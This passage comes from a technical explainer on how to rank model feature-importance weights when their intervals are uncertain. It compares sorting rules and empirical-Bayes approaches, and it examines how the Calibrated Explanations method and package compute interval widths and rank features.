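Sorting by narrowest interval first puts D at the top, although D's weight is a fifteenth of A's. D's interval is narrow only in absolute terms. Its half-width is 20% of D's weight, slightly more than the 18% for B.

Sorting by narrowest interval first can put the features a model ignores ahead of all those it uses. If no tree in an ensemble splits on a feature, TreeSHAP always gives that feature a weight of exactly zero, and an interval based on refits has zero width as long as no refit uses the feature either.

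Sorting widest first has the opposite problem. It puts a feature with no effect and a large sampling error at the top, where it stays until someone runs more samples. In the example, the rule also puts C above B, even though C is smaller and less well measured. The ranking looks reasonable at first glance only because A happens to be both the largest and the least certain weight.

Neither rule uses m, so they could find the important features only if width and magnitude were correlated. In the reruns by Madaan and colleagues, the two were barely correlated, so on data like theirs, sorting by width would be little better than ordering the features at random. Drawing extra samples for A alone would also move A down the widest-first list, even though the model hasn't changed.

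### Equal widths and shrinking widths

The other four rules return the magnitude order when all the widths are equal. If h is the same for every feature, the lower bound subtracts a constant from each magnitude, the ratio divides by a constant, the squared rule divides m² by a constant, and the shrunken rule multiplies by a constant. None of these operations changes the order of positive numbers. (The two width rules produce a complete tie.)

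The same holds for more elaborate Bayesian rules. Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, proved that when all measurements are equally precise, ranking by expected true value and ranking by probability of belonging to the top group produce the same order. More generally, most ranking rules agree whenever the units' cumulative posterior distributions never cross, a condition that Lin, Louis and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models*, credit to earlier work by Shen and Louis.

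So the choice of rule matters only when the intervals differ in width. BayesLIME and BayesSHAP should produce intervals of similar width if the features are coded as present or absent, and re-sorting such a chart by any of these four rules will usually give an order close to the order by magnitude.

The rules respond differently when the intervals narrow. Suppose taking a hundred times as many samples cuts every interval in the example to a tenth of its width without changing the weights. The lower bounds become 0.272, 0.216, 0.140 and 0.0196, which gives the order A, B, C, D. The shrunken weights give the same order, because with so little error the factors are all close to 1. The ratios all grow tenfold, so their order is still B, D, C, A. The squared rule also keeps its order of B, A, C, D.

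With unlimited sampling, the lower-bound and shrunken rules converge on the order of the true magnitudes, but the two rules that divide by the width may never do so. The ratio would still rank D above A when sampling error is negligible, even though A's weight is fifteen times as large. This is a serious defect in a rule meant to correct for sampling error.

### Misleading extremes in maps and league tables

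Statisticians studied ranking under unequal precision long before SHAP existed. In a league table of schools, as in a ranking of feature weights, each item has a point estimate and an interval, and the intervals are wider for small schools. In *League tables and their limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter examined results for 21,654 students at 325 British schools and colleges, adjusted for the students' earlier exam results. From a sample of 75 institutions, they estimated that about two thirds of pairs could not be told apart. They concluded that such rankings can help identify extreme cases for further study but should not be treated as verdicts on individual schools.

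The difficulty is greatest at the top and bottom of the table, where readers look first. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) demonstrated this with home radon levels in the mid-Atlantic United States, using surveys that measured between 1 and 261 homes in each of 274 counties. Gelman and Price took the sample sizes and the overall variation from the real data but assumed that a county's true level was unrelated to its sample size. They then calculated how likely a county was to appear on a map highlighting roughly the highest tenth of counties.

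With raw averages, their formulas give a county with one measured home a 20% chance of being highlighted, compared with 7% for a county with 261, because a single high reading is enough to highlight a poorly sampled county. Shrunken averages reverse the bias, with chances of 2.4% for the county with one home and 13% for the one with 261. Shrinkage pulls a poorly sampled county so close to the overall mean that it hardly ever stands out, even if its true level is high.

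Rankings by statistical significance also favour well-sampled counties, because with enough measurements even a county slightly above the average is significantly above it. Ranking by the ratio m/h has this bias, which benefits feature D. Gelman and Price found a score with no such bias in their model, the estimate divided by its total standard deviation, √(τ² + s²). In the running example, B scores 1.453 and A scores 1.448, practically a tie. But Gelman and Price did not recommend the score as a general solution, because it no longer estimates the quantity of interest. Among the counties it highlights, the poorly sampled ones would still have lower true levels on average.

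Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, give an example from basketball. Of the 461 players who attempted a free throw in the 2013–14 NBA season, 13 never missed. A ranking by raw percentage puts these 13 first, although their median number of attempts was four, compared with 82 for the league. The usual remedy is to require a minimum number of successful throws. The broadcaster ESPN required 125, which excluded Ray Allen, who had made 105 of 116. A chart that hides every feature whose interval is wider than some limit would have the same flaw, since it could leave out a large weight like A's.

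Ranking by certainty about the sign can fail badly when the aim is to find the largest values. Gu and Koenker simulated a population in which 85% of units had a true value of −1, 10% had 0.5 and 5% had 5, measured with errors of very different sizes. Ranking by the probability that a unit's value is positive, the Bayesian counterpart of the ratio, found 39% of the top 5%. Ranking by the probability that a unit belongs to the top 5% found 69% of them, with the same limit on false selections. The first rule did badly because precisely measured units with a value of 0.5 were almost certainly positive, so they displaced some units with a value of 5.

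### Matching the rule to a purpose

Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, considered three goals: estimating each unit's value, estimating how the values are distributed, and ranking the units. No single set of estimates is best for all three, so a user has to decide which mistakes matter. Statisticians express this decision as a loss function, which assigns a penalty to every possible mistake. The best rule for a purpose has the lowest expected loss, given the data and the prior.

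| Purpose | What counts as a loss | Sort by | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture as much true weight as possible in k places | True weight left out | Expected magnitude | B, A, C, D |
| Get the right top-k set | Each feature on the wrong side of the cut | Probability of being in the top k | B, A, C, D for k = 2 |
| Get the whole order right | Squared error in each position | Expected position | B, A, C, D |
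| State the direction of each effect | A wrong sign | Ratio | B, D, C, A |
| Choose features for costly follow-up | Mainly overstated weights | Lower bound | B, C, A, D |
| Decide where to sample more | Samples that cannot change the top k | Overlap at the cut-off | A and C next for k = 2 |

The results for the first three purposes assume independent normal errors and τ = 0.15. The true weight of A then has an expected value of 0.157 and a standard deviation of 0.103. The corresponding magnitudes are 0.216 and 0.020 for B, 0.134 and 0.048 for C, and 0.020 and 0.002 for D.

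A data scientist who can select only k features and wants to maximise the expected total magnitude of their weights should choose the k with the largest expected magnitudes. This choice is optimal because the expected total is the sum of the individual expectations. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (Coey and Hung, 2022) analyses this problem for signed values. The expected magnitude of A is 0.163, slightly above its shrunken weight of 0.157, because the true weight could be negative and its magnitude would still be positive. The top two features by this rule, B and A, have an expected total of 0.379. The lower-bound rule selects B and C, with a total of 0.351, and the ratio selects B and D, with 0.236.

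A user who only cares whether the top-k set is correct has a different loss, in which a near miss counts as much as a bad one. Lin and colleagues showed that the best rule for this loss sorts by the posterior probability of belonging to the top group. For k = 2, this probability is 98% for B, 59% for A, 43% for C and practically zero for D. The loss does not depend on the order inside the top group, so Lin and colleagues also propose a two-stage rule that uses these probabilities to choose the group and then sorts its members by expected position.

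Sorting by the chance of exceeding a fixed threshold is closely related, and in the example the order changes with the threshold:

| Threshold for the true magnitude | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 72% | 100% | 76% | 0% | B, C, A, D |
| 0.20 | 34% | 79% | 9% | 0% | B, A, C, D |
| 0.25 | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% | A, B, C, D |

Whether a wide interval should lower or raise a feature's position depends on how high the threshold for the list is. Uncertainty counts against A at a threshold of 0.10, because its true weight might be lower, but counts in its favour at 0.25, because A's true weight might be higher and B's almost certainly isn't.

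Henderson and Newton's r-value ranks units without fixing a single threshold in advance. For every fraction α between 0 and 1, the method finds the value that separates the top α of the population from the rest, then ranks units by their probability of exceeding it. A unit's r-value is the smallest α at which the unit falls in the top α of the ranking for that α. Under their model, sorting by r-value gives the largest expected overlap between the reported and true top lists, for a list of any length.

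Henderson and Newton tested r-values on the basketball data by ranking the players halfway through the season. Brian Roberts, who had made all 18 of his free throws, ranked second by r-value and twelfth by shrunken percentage. He finished the season with the best percentage among players who met ESPN's minimum. One player is weak evidence, but in repeated simulations based on the full season's results, r-values also identified the best shooters more accurately than either raw or shrunken percentages. The method requires an estimate of how the true values are distributed, which Henderson and Newton based on 461 players. A model with a dozen features provides much less data for that estimate.

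If the whole order matters, a natural loss is the squared difference between each feature's reported and true position. The best score is then the expected position, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other feature is truly larger:

E(position of i) = 1 + Σ P(mⱼ > mᵢ)

where the sum runs over all other features j and m stands here for the true magnitude. The expected positions are 1.35 for B, 2.18 for A, 2.53 for C and 3.94 for D. Henderson and Hartman point out that sorting by shrunken values is often not optimal for this loss, though here the two orders agree. Lin and colleagues found that the expected position performs well under many different losses, which makes it a sensible default, but that even optimal ranks can be poor when the data are noisy.

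A ranking by shrunken magnitude can still be unreliable. The raw magnitudes of A and C are 0.15 apart, but their shrunken magnitudes are only 0.023 apart, and the probability that C is truly the larger is 42%. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter also found, in Scottish health data, that shrinkage made the individual estimates more accurate but the ranks more uncertain. Gu and Koenker calculated how well the best possible rule does when all errors have the same variance and the true values vary as much as the errors. Slightly more than half of the units it placed in the top 10% did not belong there.

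For a reader who wants to know whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, the mistake that matters is a wrong sign. With a normal error and no prior, the probability of a wrong sign is Φ(−m/s), so sorting by the ratio m/s lists features from the most to the least certain sign. This probability is 1.8% for A and 0.2% for C. It is negligible for B and D, whose weights are both about ten standard errors from zero, so they are effectively tied for this purpose even though the ratio ranks B above D. A chart could instead mark the features whose sign is in doubt and leave the order alone.

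The lower bound suits follow-up work in which an overstated weight is expensive, such as a laboratory experiment on each selected gene. The lower end of a 95% interval is the best estimate of a weight if overstating it is 39 times as bad as understating it by the same amount, because the odds that the true value lies above that end are 39 to 1. Anyone who sorts by this lower end needs a reason to treat overstatement as that much worse. If overstating is only three times as bad, the best estimate is the 25th percentile of the distribution, m − 0.67s. This gives B 0.206, A 0.204, C 0.116 and D 0.019, so B and A are almost level. C passes A only when the ratio is above about 18.

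Comparing lower bounds is also a problem when the bounds describe worst cases that cannot happen together. The tree-based intervals of Zhu and colleagues allow for a fixed total number of extra training cases of unknown class. In the pessimistic version, each bound assumes that these cases fall into whichever leaves would shift that feature's weight the most. The worst case for feature A may put them in one leaf and the worst case for feature B in another, in which case the two lower bounds cannot both occur. The difference between two SHAP values is also a weighted sum of leaf values, so a user can compare two features by computing the range of that difference directly.

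### Using widths to decide where to sample

Wide intervals are useful when a user can still run more samples, but even then, sorting all features by width wastes effort. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) considers a lender who must tell a refused applicant the top k reasons. The usual procedure keeps sampling until every interval is narrower than some tolerance ε. In one of the paper's examples, a feature with a very noisy estimate was so far ahead of the rest that it clearly belonged in the top four, so more samples for it could not change the set.

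Their stopping rule depends only on the cut-off between the current top k features and the rest. The procedure stops when the highest upper bound among the other features exceeds the lowest lower bound among the top k by no more than ε. Every selected feature is then within ε of the true kth-largest value, with a probability that the user sets in advance. Each interval needs a higher confidence level than that probability, because all of them must hold at once. For example, four 95% intervals guarantee a joint level of only 80%.

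The original method ranks signed SHAP values, but it also works for magnitudes. For k = 2 in the running example, the top set is A and B. The lowest lower bound in that set is A's 0.02, and the highest upper bound outside it is C's 0.25. The two intervals overlap by 0.23, so A and C should get the next samples. For k = 3, the same comparison is between A's 0.02 and D's 0.024, an overlap of 0.004. With a tolerance of 0.005, sampling can stop immediately, even though A has the widest interval.

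On common credit datasets, Kariyappa and colleagues needed on average about a fifth as many samples as the usual procedure. Part of the reduction comes from directing samples to the two features at the cut-off, which requires a method that estimates one feature at a time. Kernel SHAP estimates all weights in a single regression, so it can use the stopping rule but not the targeted sampling.

### The objection from fidelity

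Re-sorting can make an explanation worse. If the model really does give A a weight of 0.30, A is its most important feature, but every rule in the first table except widest first moves A down, and the ratio moves it to last place. The new chart then describes the model less accurately than the magnitude order did, no matter how much A's weight varies elsewhere, and an applicant who reads only the first line misses the main reason for the refusal.

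This objection is decisive against sorting with refit intervals, at least when the question is about a deployed model. If TreeSHAP returns 0.30 for A, the spread across retrained models isn't an error in that number. The relevant standard error is zero, and with s = 0 the shrunken rule gives the same order as sorting by magnitude. Refit intervals should influence the order only when the question is about what the training procedure tends to produce.

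When the uncertainty comes from sampling, A's weight of 0.30 is an estimate, and the feature with the largest estimate is the most likely to be overestimated. With τ = 0.15, the probability that A's true weight is larger than B's is 29%. When it is larger, the difference averages 0.066, so putting B first has an expected loss of 0.29 × 0.066, or 0.019. Putting A first has an expected loss of 0.072, so putting B first gives a chart that is closer to the model on average.

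Coey and Hung make a more general argument of this kind. Selection mistakes mostly involve units near the cut-off, where a wrongly selected unit is nearly as good as the one it displaces, so the loss from having to estimate the prior is small when the data contain many units. They confirmed this in simulations based on 4,677 internet experiments. The argument applies to a user who is interested in total weight, but not to a lender who has to name the correct top reason, because a reason with nearly as much weight is still the wrong one.

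The reply also depends on the prior. Without one, the probability that A is truly larger than B is 71%, and the same expected-loss calculation favours A. The case for demoting A therefore rests on the assumption that weights as large as 0.30 are unusual in this model. That is plausible if the model relies a little on each of many features, but not if it relies mainly on one. Henderson and Newton found that their r-values performed less well when the true values had heavier tails than the normal distribution they assumed, as would happen with one or two dominant features.

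The rule also assumes that an interval's width is unrelated to the true weight. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) covers the case where the two are related, using the selection of American Census tracts as an example. They can easily be related for feature weights, because a feature that the model ignores has a weight near zero and often a very narrow interval. A narrow interval may therefore be a sign of a small weight. The common τ would then be too large for the precisely measured features and too small for the others, and the rule would shrink a weight like A's too much.

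Shrunken weights also no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. In the example, their total falls from 0.39 to 0.26. A chart can avoid this by sorting by the shrunken weights but displaying the original ones, though the bars then no longer decrease from top to bottom and the chart needs a note explaining why. If the model is available and sampling takes little compute, running more samples is usually better than re-sorting, because it reduces the error in A's weight and doesn't assume how large the model's weights are likely to be.

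## How does Calibrated Explanations compute interval widths and sort by them?

Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Calibrated Explanations* for models that choose between two classes, and published it as a Python package of the same name. Every feature weight comes with an interval, whose width depends on labelled cases that the developer keeps out of training. The method draws no random sample of perturbations, so drawing more samples is not a way to narrow the intervals. The package's plots have a ranking option called "uncertainty" which, according to the source code, does not sort features by interval width, although a user would expect it to.

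### From a score to a probability interval

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the applicants to whom it gives a 70% default risk actually default. Many models are poorly calibrated. Löfström and colleagues question the value of explaining such a model, so their method corrects the model's probabilities before explaining them.

The correction uses a technique called Venn-Abers. The developer splits the labelled data into a proper training set, used to train the model, and a calibration set. The trained model scores every calibration case, and isotonic regression then converts the scores into probabilities by fitting a step function that never falls as the score rises. If the share of defaults drops from one group of scores to the next higher one, isotonic regression merges the groups and uses the share of defaults in the merged group.

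A new case x has a score but no label yet. Venn-Abers therefore fits the step function twice, once with x added to the calibration set as a 0 and once with x added as a 1. The two fits give two probabilities at the score of x, p₀ and p₁, and these are the ends of the probability interval. When a single number is needed, the method uses a regularised mean, which lies slightly closer to 0.5 than the midpoint does:

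p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

The true label is either 0 or 1, so one of the two fits used the right label. The probability from that fit is calibrated if the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Nobody knows which end of the interval is calibrated, and the interval has no confidence level such as 95%.

Suppose a lender's scorecard can return only four scores and the calibration set has 96 past applicants (the numbers are invented):

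| Score | Calibration cases | Defaults | Interval for a new case | Regularised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 49 | 7 | [0.14, 0.16] | 0.157 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | [0.40, 0.60] | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 19 | 13 | [0.65, 0.70] | 0.667 |
| 0.85 | 24 | 22 | [0.88, 0.92] | 0.885 |

A new applicant with a score of 0.70 joins a group of 19 earlier applicants, 13 of whom defaulted. The share of defaults is 13/20 if the new applicant is counted as a 0 and 14/20 if counted as a 1, so the interval is 1/20 wide. For a group of N earlier cases, the width is generally 1/(N + 1). Zhu and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a tree leaf with one extra training case. The calculation is more complicated when the extra case causes two groups to merge, but intervals are still narrow where many calibration cases have similar scores and wide where few do.

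### From the interval to a feature weight

To get a feature's weight, the method changes that feature and leaves the others alone. For a categorical feature it tries every other value. For a numerical feature, a decision tree with a single split chooses a threshold, and the method substitutes the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the calibration values on the other side of it. Each altered case goes through the model and Venn-Abers, which gives p₀′, p₁′ and p′. With k altered cases,

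weight = p − (1/k) Σ p′

lower bound = p − (1/k) Σ p₁′

upper bound = p − (1/k) Σ p₀′

A feature's weight is the calibrated prediction minus the average calibrated prediction after that feature is changed. Unlike SHAP values, these weights do not add up to a fixed total, because each measures the effect of changing one feature by itself.

Say the applicant with the score of 0.70 has a low income, has missed a payment and owns a home. Each feature is yes-or-no, so it has one alternative value. With a higher income the score would be 0.20, without the missed payment 0.50, and without the home 0.85.

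| Feature | Score after the change | Weight | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.20 | 0.510 | [0.507, 0.527] | 0.02 |
| Owns a home | 0.85 | −0.218 | [−0.253, −0.213] | 0.04 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 | 0.167 | [0.067, 0.267] | 0.20 |

Subtracting the lower bound from the upper bound removes p:

width = (1/k) Σ (p₁′ − p₀′)

A feature's interval is therefore exactly as wide as the average probability interval at the altered inputs. The missed payment has the widest interval because removing it leads to a score that only four calibration cases share. The width of the applicant's own interval, 0.05, doesn't affect the width of any of the three feature intervals.

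Sorting this example by width, widest first, reverses the order by magnitude. Löfström and colleagues show a milder case from a diabetes dataset. Glucose had the largest weight, 0.11 towards diabetes. Blood pressure had the smallest weight of the four features shown and the widest interval, which included zero.

### What the width leaves out

It is tempting to read a wide interval as doubt about how much the model relies on a feature. A feature that the scorecard ignores shows why this is wrong. Changing it leaves the score at 0.70, so its weight is exactly zero, but its interval runs from −0.033 to 0.017. The width of 0.05 is more than twice that of low income, although there is no doubt at all that the model ignores the feature. What is uncertain is the true default rate among applicants with a score of 0.70. (The software leaves features with a weight of zero out of the chart.)

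The width does not include sampling uncertainty. Löfström and colleagues explained the same cases 30 times on 25 datasets, changing only the random seed, and measured the variance of the most influential feature's weight. The variance averaged less than 10⁻³², which is rounding error.

The interval width also leaves out the uncertainty from refitting the model, which is large. When the model was retrained on new training and calibration sets in each of 30 runs, the variance of the same weight averaged 0.015 for XGBoost and 0.012 for random forests. The corresponding standard deviations, 0.11 to 0.12, are as large as the Glucose weight in the diabetes example. The paper calls the method fairly robust because the models' own probabilities varied about as much, with a variance of 0.016. This is a fair defence, since an explanation should change when the prediction does, but it doesn't show whether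 the top feature would stay on top. The test did not count changes of rank or check how often the intervals contained the weight from a retrained model.

The applicant's own probability is also uncertain, but the feature intervals are calculated as if it were exact. Changing it shifts all weights equally, which doesn't affect the order of two weights with the same sign but can change the order of two with opposite signs. At p = 0.667, owning a home (0.218) ranks above the missed payment (0.167). At p = 0.70, which is still inside the applicant's interval, the magnitudes are 0.185 and 0.200, so the order reverses, which the two feature intervals do not show.

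The calibration guarantee also weakens for altered inputs. Changing one feature can produce a combination that hardly ever occurs, such as a high income with an occupation that never pays one. The follow-up paper by Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023), *Calibrated Explanations for Regression*, states that the feature intervals may therefore lack the calibrator's guarantees. It adds that the model and the calibrator should indicate that such an input is strange, though perhaps not how strange. Venn-Abers may not indicate even that it is strange, because it receives only the score. An applicant with an absurd combination of features and a score of 0.20 gets the same narrow interval as the 49 ordinary applicants.

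These intervals therefore work with only some sorting rules. Calculating a feature's shrunken weight, its probability of being in the top k or its expected position requires a standard error, which can't be obtained by dividing the half-width of a Venn-Abers interval by 1.96.

### How calibration changes the order

Calibration can reorder features even if the intervals aren't used. On the scorecard's raw scores, removing the missed payment changes the score by 0.20 and removing the home changes it by 0.15, so the missed payment ranks second. After calibration, the home ranks second because removing it changes the probability by 0.218, compared with 0.167 for the missed payment. The order changes because calibration shrinks differences between scores of 0.50 and 0.70 and widens those between 0.70 and 0.85.

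The calibrated order is faithful to the scorecard and calibrator together, so it suits a lender that decides on the calibrated probability. If the lender decides on the raw score instead, the chart describes a different model from the one the lender used to refuse the applicant. Isotonic regression can also hide a feature's influence completely. Its step function is flat between neighbouring calibration scores, so a feature that moves the score only within such a gap gets a weight of zero, and the software drops it from the chart.

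Calibration made almost no difference to stability in the one direct comparison that Löfström and colleagues report, which was for regression. They ran LIME and SHAP on a random forest's predictions of California house prices, with and without calibration. When they retrained the forest for each of 100 runs, the variance of the top weight was 0.00087 with calibration and 0.00088 without it for LIME, and 0.00014 in both cases for SHAP. This is to be expected, because their calibration for regression adds the same constant to every prediction, and the constant cancels in LIME and SHAP weights, which depend on differences between predictions. The result may not hold for classification, where calibration stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others.

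### Why regression intervals are almost equally wide

For models that predict a number, the method replaces Venn-Abers with a conformal predictive system. This also uses a calibration set. It records the residual of each calibration case, r = y − h(x), where y is the true value and h(x) is the model's prediction. For a new case it adds all of these residuals to the new prediction, and the resulting set of values serves as a probability distribution for the unknown outcome. The median replaces the calibrated probability, and by default the 5th and 95th percentiles replace p₀ and p₁. Writing r₅, r₅₀ and r₉₅ for percentiles of the residuals, the 90% interval for any case x is

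[h(x) + r₅, h(x) + r₉₅]

Its width is r₉₅ − r₅, which does not depend on x. Every altered input therefore has an interval of this width, and so does every feature weight. The weight is h(x) minus the average of h(x′) over the altered inputs, because the median residual cancels, and its interval is

[weight − (r₉₅ − r₅₀), weight + (r₅₀ − r₅)]

Every feature gets the same band, shifted to its own weight. Sorting by width would produce a tie.

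The worked example in the regression paper is consistent with this. The predicted price of a California house is about $285,000, with a 90% interval from $215,000 to $370,000, so it extends $70,000 below the median and $85,000 above it. The house's northern location has a weight of about −$95,000, so the formula gives an interval from −$180,000 to −$25,000. This is close to the interval of roughly −$180,000 to −$30,000 that Löfström and colleagues read off their chart. They also note that the intervals all have similar widths when the method uses no difficulty estimate, as in this example.

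They go too far when they interpret an interval that includes zero as meaning that the feature might affect the price in either direction. Median income has a weight of about +$60,000, and its interval includes zero only because individual houses sell for tens of thousands of dollars more or less than the model predicts. The interval describes how far the actual price of one house with a different median income could lie from this house's predicted price. It does not measure uncertainty about the model's use of median income, which the formula gives exactly, or about the average effect of income on prices.

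The bands can change the ranking merely because the model's errors are skewed. In the house example, the end of the interval nearest zero is $85,000 from a positive weight but $70,000 from a negative one. The lower-bound rule would therefore score a weight of +$100,000 at $15,000 and a weight of −$90,000 at $20,000, which ranks the smaller weight first. The earlier result that equal widths preserve the order by magnitude doesn't apply here, because it assumed intervals centred on the weight.

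Widths differ between features only if the user adds a difficulty estimate. This is a number σ(x) that is larger where predictions are harder. The method divides the calibration residuals by their difficulty and multiplies them by σ again for each new input, which makes the interval at x proportional to σ(x). The width of a feature's interval then reflects how difficult the altered inputs are. The package offers four estimates:

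- the distance to the nearest neighbours in the training data
- the spread of the neighbours' true values
- the size of the model's errors on the neighbours
- the variance among the members of an ensemble, such as the trees of a random forest

The difficulty estimates can easily disagree. For example, a crowded district with very uneven prices is easy by distance but difficult by spread, so the order by width depends on which estimate the user picks. The variance among trees comes closest to refit uncertainty because each tree has trained on a different sample. Difficulty estimates also make explanations slower. In the paper's test, a factual explanation took 0.27 seconds without one, 1.0 second with the variance among trees and 1.7 to 1.8 seconds with any of the other three.

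A user can also ask for the probability that the price is below a threshold. The method then uses half of the calibration set for the conformal step and the other half for Venn-Abers, and the interval widths again vary a lot between features. These explanations are less stable. With the model and data fixed, the top weight had a variance of 0.0022 across random seeds, which is a standard deviation of about 0.05 on the probability scale.

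### What the software's ranking options do

Factual explanations give each feature a weight for its present value. Their plots have three ranking options, `feature_weight`, `uncertainty` and `ensured`, which are implemented in Calibrated Explanations' *Source code for calibrated_explanations.explanations.explanation*. The default, `feature_weight`, ranks features by the magnitude of their weights. The width of a weight's interval only breaks ties, in favour of the wider interval.

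A helper function called `rank_features` does the sorting. It arranges the features from the smallest value to the largest and keeps the end of the list. If a programmer gives it nothing but interval widths, the widest intervals come out on top, which is the widest-first rule and has all the faults of sorting by width alone. But the plot's `uncertainty` option does not give it interval widths. It sets a parameter w to 1 and switches to the `ensured` option, whose score, in Calibrated Explanations' *Source code for calibrated_explanations.utils.helper*, is

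(1 − w) · (1 − U) + w · P

for w between 0 and 1. U is the width of a probability interval and P is a predicted probability. At w = 1 the term with U disappears, so the option called `uncertainty` sorts by predicted probability, highest first.

This looks like a mistake. In the formula, w is the weight of the prediction, so ranking by uncertainty alone requires w = 0. The documentation describes w as the weight of the uncertainty, which would make 1 the right setting. With w = 0, the narrowest intervals would come first, because the score contains 1 − U.

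Neither option is likely to produce a useful order for single features. For each of them, the plotting code supplies the prediction and interval of the original case instead of those of the altered one. All features should then receive the same score:

| What the user asks for | What determines the order | Result for the loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| `feature_weight` | Magnitude of the weight | Low income, home, missed payment |
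| `uncertainty` | Predicted probability of the original case | Tie at 0.667 |
| `ensured`, w = 0.5 | Probability and interval width of the original case | Tie at 0.808 |
| `rank_features` with widths only | Width of the weight's interval, widest first | Missed payment, home, low income |

In a tie, the displayed order depends only on how the sorting routine treats equal values, regardless of the weights or their intervals. The sorting options can make a difference when the user adds rules that combine several features, because each combination has its own prediction. To sort single features by width, the user has to take the bounds from the explanation and do the sorting separately.

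### The ensured ranking

The `ensured` score makes more sense in its original setting. Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, proposed it for alternative explanations, which are statements about what the model would predict if a feature had another value. One case can have dozens of these, and the ranking is meant to find the ones that lead to a more certain prediction. They call an alternative "ensured" if its probability interval is narrower than that of the original case. Their full formula allows w to be negative:

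rank = (1 − |w|) · (1 − U) ± |w| · P

U and P are both values for the alternative, and P is the probability of the class the model predicts for the original case. P has a plus sign if w is zero or positive and a minus sign if w is negative. At w = 0, only the width counts and the narrowest interval comes first, while at w = 1, only the probability counts. The recommended value is w = 0.5, which weights them equally. A negative w favours alternatives that make the predicted class less likely.

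The model predicts that the loan applicant will default, and the three possible changes score as follows:

| w | Higher income | No missed payment | No home | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.800 | 0.960 | Income, home, payment |
| 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.650 | 0.922 | Home, payment, income |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.500 | 0.885 | Home, payment, income |
| −0.5 | 0.412 | 0.150 | 0.038 | Income, payment, home |

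At the recommended setting, the change in income ranks last, although it has by far the largest effect on the prediction. The formula has no term for feature weight. When a feature has one alternative value, P equals the original probability minus the feature's weight, so a positive w favours features with large negative weights, whose change would make the predicted default even more likely. This ranking is useful for someone looking for ways to make a prediction firmer, but it does not order features by importance. Applying the formula to factual weights would rank the main reason for this refusal last.

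At w = 0.5 the score is (1 + P − U)/2, which sorts alternatives by P − U. Since P lies near the middle of its interval, P − U is roughly the interval's lower end minus half its width. The recommended setting therefore penalizes uncertainty more heavily than sorting by the lower end, which would require a w of about two thirds.

The probability may still affect the ranking more than the width does, because it usually varies much more. In the same paper, most interval widths for the Wine data are below 0.10, while probabilities can range from 0 to 1. In one of the paper's California Housing examples, the top alternatives at w = 0.5 raised the probability greatly but made the interval slightly wider. A user who wanted a more certain prediction would have had to go down to the third alternative. The code can rescale both to the same range before combining them, but does not by default.

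### The Wine and California Housing experiments

Löfström and colleagues counted how many alternatives the method generates and how many of them are ensured. They trained random forests on 4,898 wines and 20,640 records of California housing, using 100 or 500 calibration cases. For the housing data, the prediction was whether the value was below a threshold. These are the average numbers of alternatives:

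| Dataset and type of alternative | Calibration cases | Alternatives | Ensured | Share ensured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, single features | 100 | 13.03 | 4.67 | 36% |
| Wine, single features | 500 | 15.23 | 6.39 | 42% |
| Wine, with combinations | 100 | 33.84 | 10.53 | 31% |
| Wine, with combinations | 500 | 39.00 | 17.34 | 44% |
| California, single features | 100 | 26.45 | 12.41 | 47% |
| California, single features | 500 | 28.38 | 16.68 | 59% |
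| California, with combinations | 100 | 71.18 | 33.89 | 48% |
| California, with combinations | 500 | 73.80 | 36.36 | 49% |

A case can have up to 74 alternatives, so some filter is clearly necessary. Keeping just the ensured alternatives removes only about half of them, which is a reasonable argument for ranking them as well.

The counts are also evidence that the widths depend on how much data the developer sets aside for calibration. In the housing data, the number of single-feature alternatives whose interval included 0.5, leaving the predicted class in doubt, fell from 4.33 to 0.80 when the calibration set grew from 100 to 500 cases. A developer can therefore make many uncertain alternatives certain by enlarging the calibration set, without improving the model.

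The experiments do not test the ranking itself. They don't compare it with ranking by magnitude or any other rule, check the top alternatives against real outcomes, or involve users. The other evidence is charts for individual cases, which show that the formula selects what it was written to select. In the most detailed chart, lowering a wine's chlorides from 0.06 to below 0.04 makes its predicted class more probable and the interval narrower, and this change appears in four of the ten top-ranked alternatives. But that ranking used w = 1, which ignores the width and sorts by probability alone, and almost all the alternatives for this wine had narrower intervals than the original prediction.

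## Can the magnitude order be kept and its uncertain positions marked?

A more cautious use of intervals than the reordering rules so far is to leave the bars in magnitude order and mark which parts of that order are secure. A lender's chart could show, for instance, that income is among the top three reasons but that its exact position is uncertain. This keeps the weights and their order as the explanation method returned them, so it avoids the fidelity objection and requires no assumption about how large the model's weights are likely to be. Deciding which comparisons are secure is difficult, however, and the obvious method of checking whether intervals overlap often gives the wrong answer.

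### Why overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

Take two features with weights of 0.30 and 0.22, each with a 95% interval that extends 0.05 to either side. The intervals are [0.25, 0.35] and [0.17, 0.27], and they overlap. But the order depends on the difference between the weights, 0.08, and this difference has an interval of its own. Its half-width depends on the two half-widths and the correlation of the errors, in the same way that s in the swap formula depends on the two standard deviations:

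| Correlation of the errors | Interval of the difference | Is the order secure? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | [0.058, 0.102] | Yes |
| 0 | [0.009, 0.151] | Yes |
| −0.9 | [−0.017, 0.177] | No |

The half-width of the interval for the difference reaches 0.10, the sum of the two half-widths, only if the correlation is −1. Checking for overlap assumes this worst case, so the order is secure whatever the correlation if the two intervals do not overlap. If they do, the check cannot determine whether the order is secure.

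An interval for the difference between two features that contains zero doesn't prove a tie either. For features A and B in the running example, the interval is [−0.20, 0.36] if the errors are independent, so A could be far above B or well below it. Showing that two features are practically equal requires an interval that is both narrow and close to zero.

### Rank intervals

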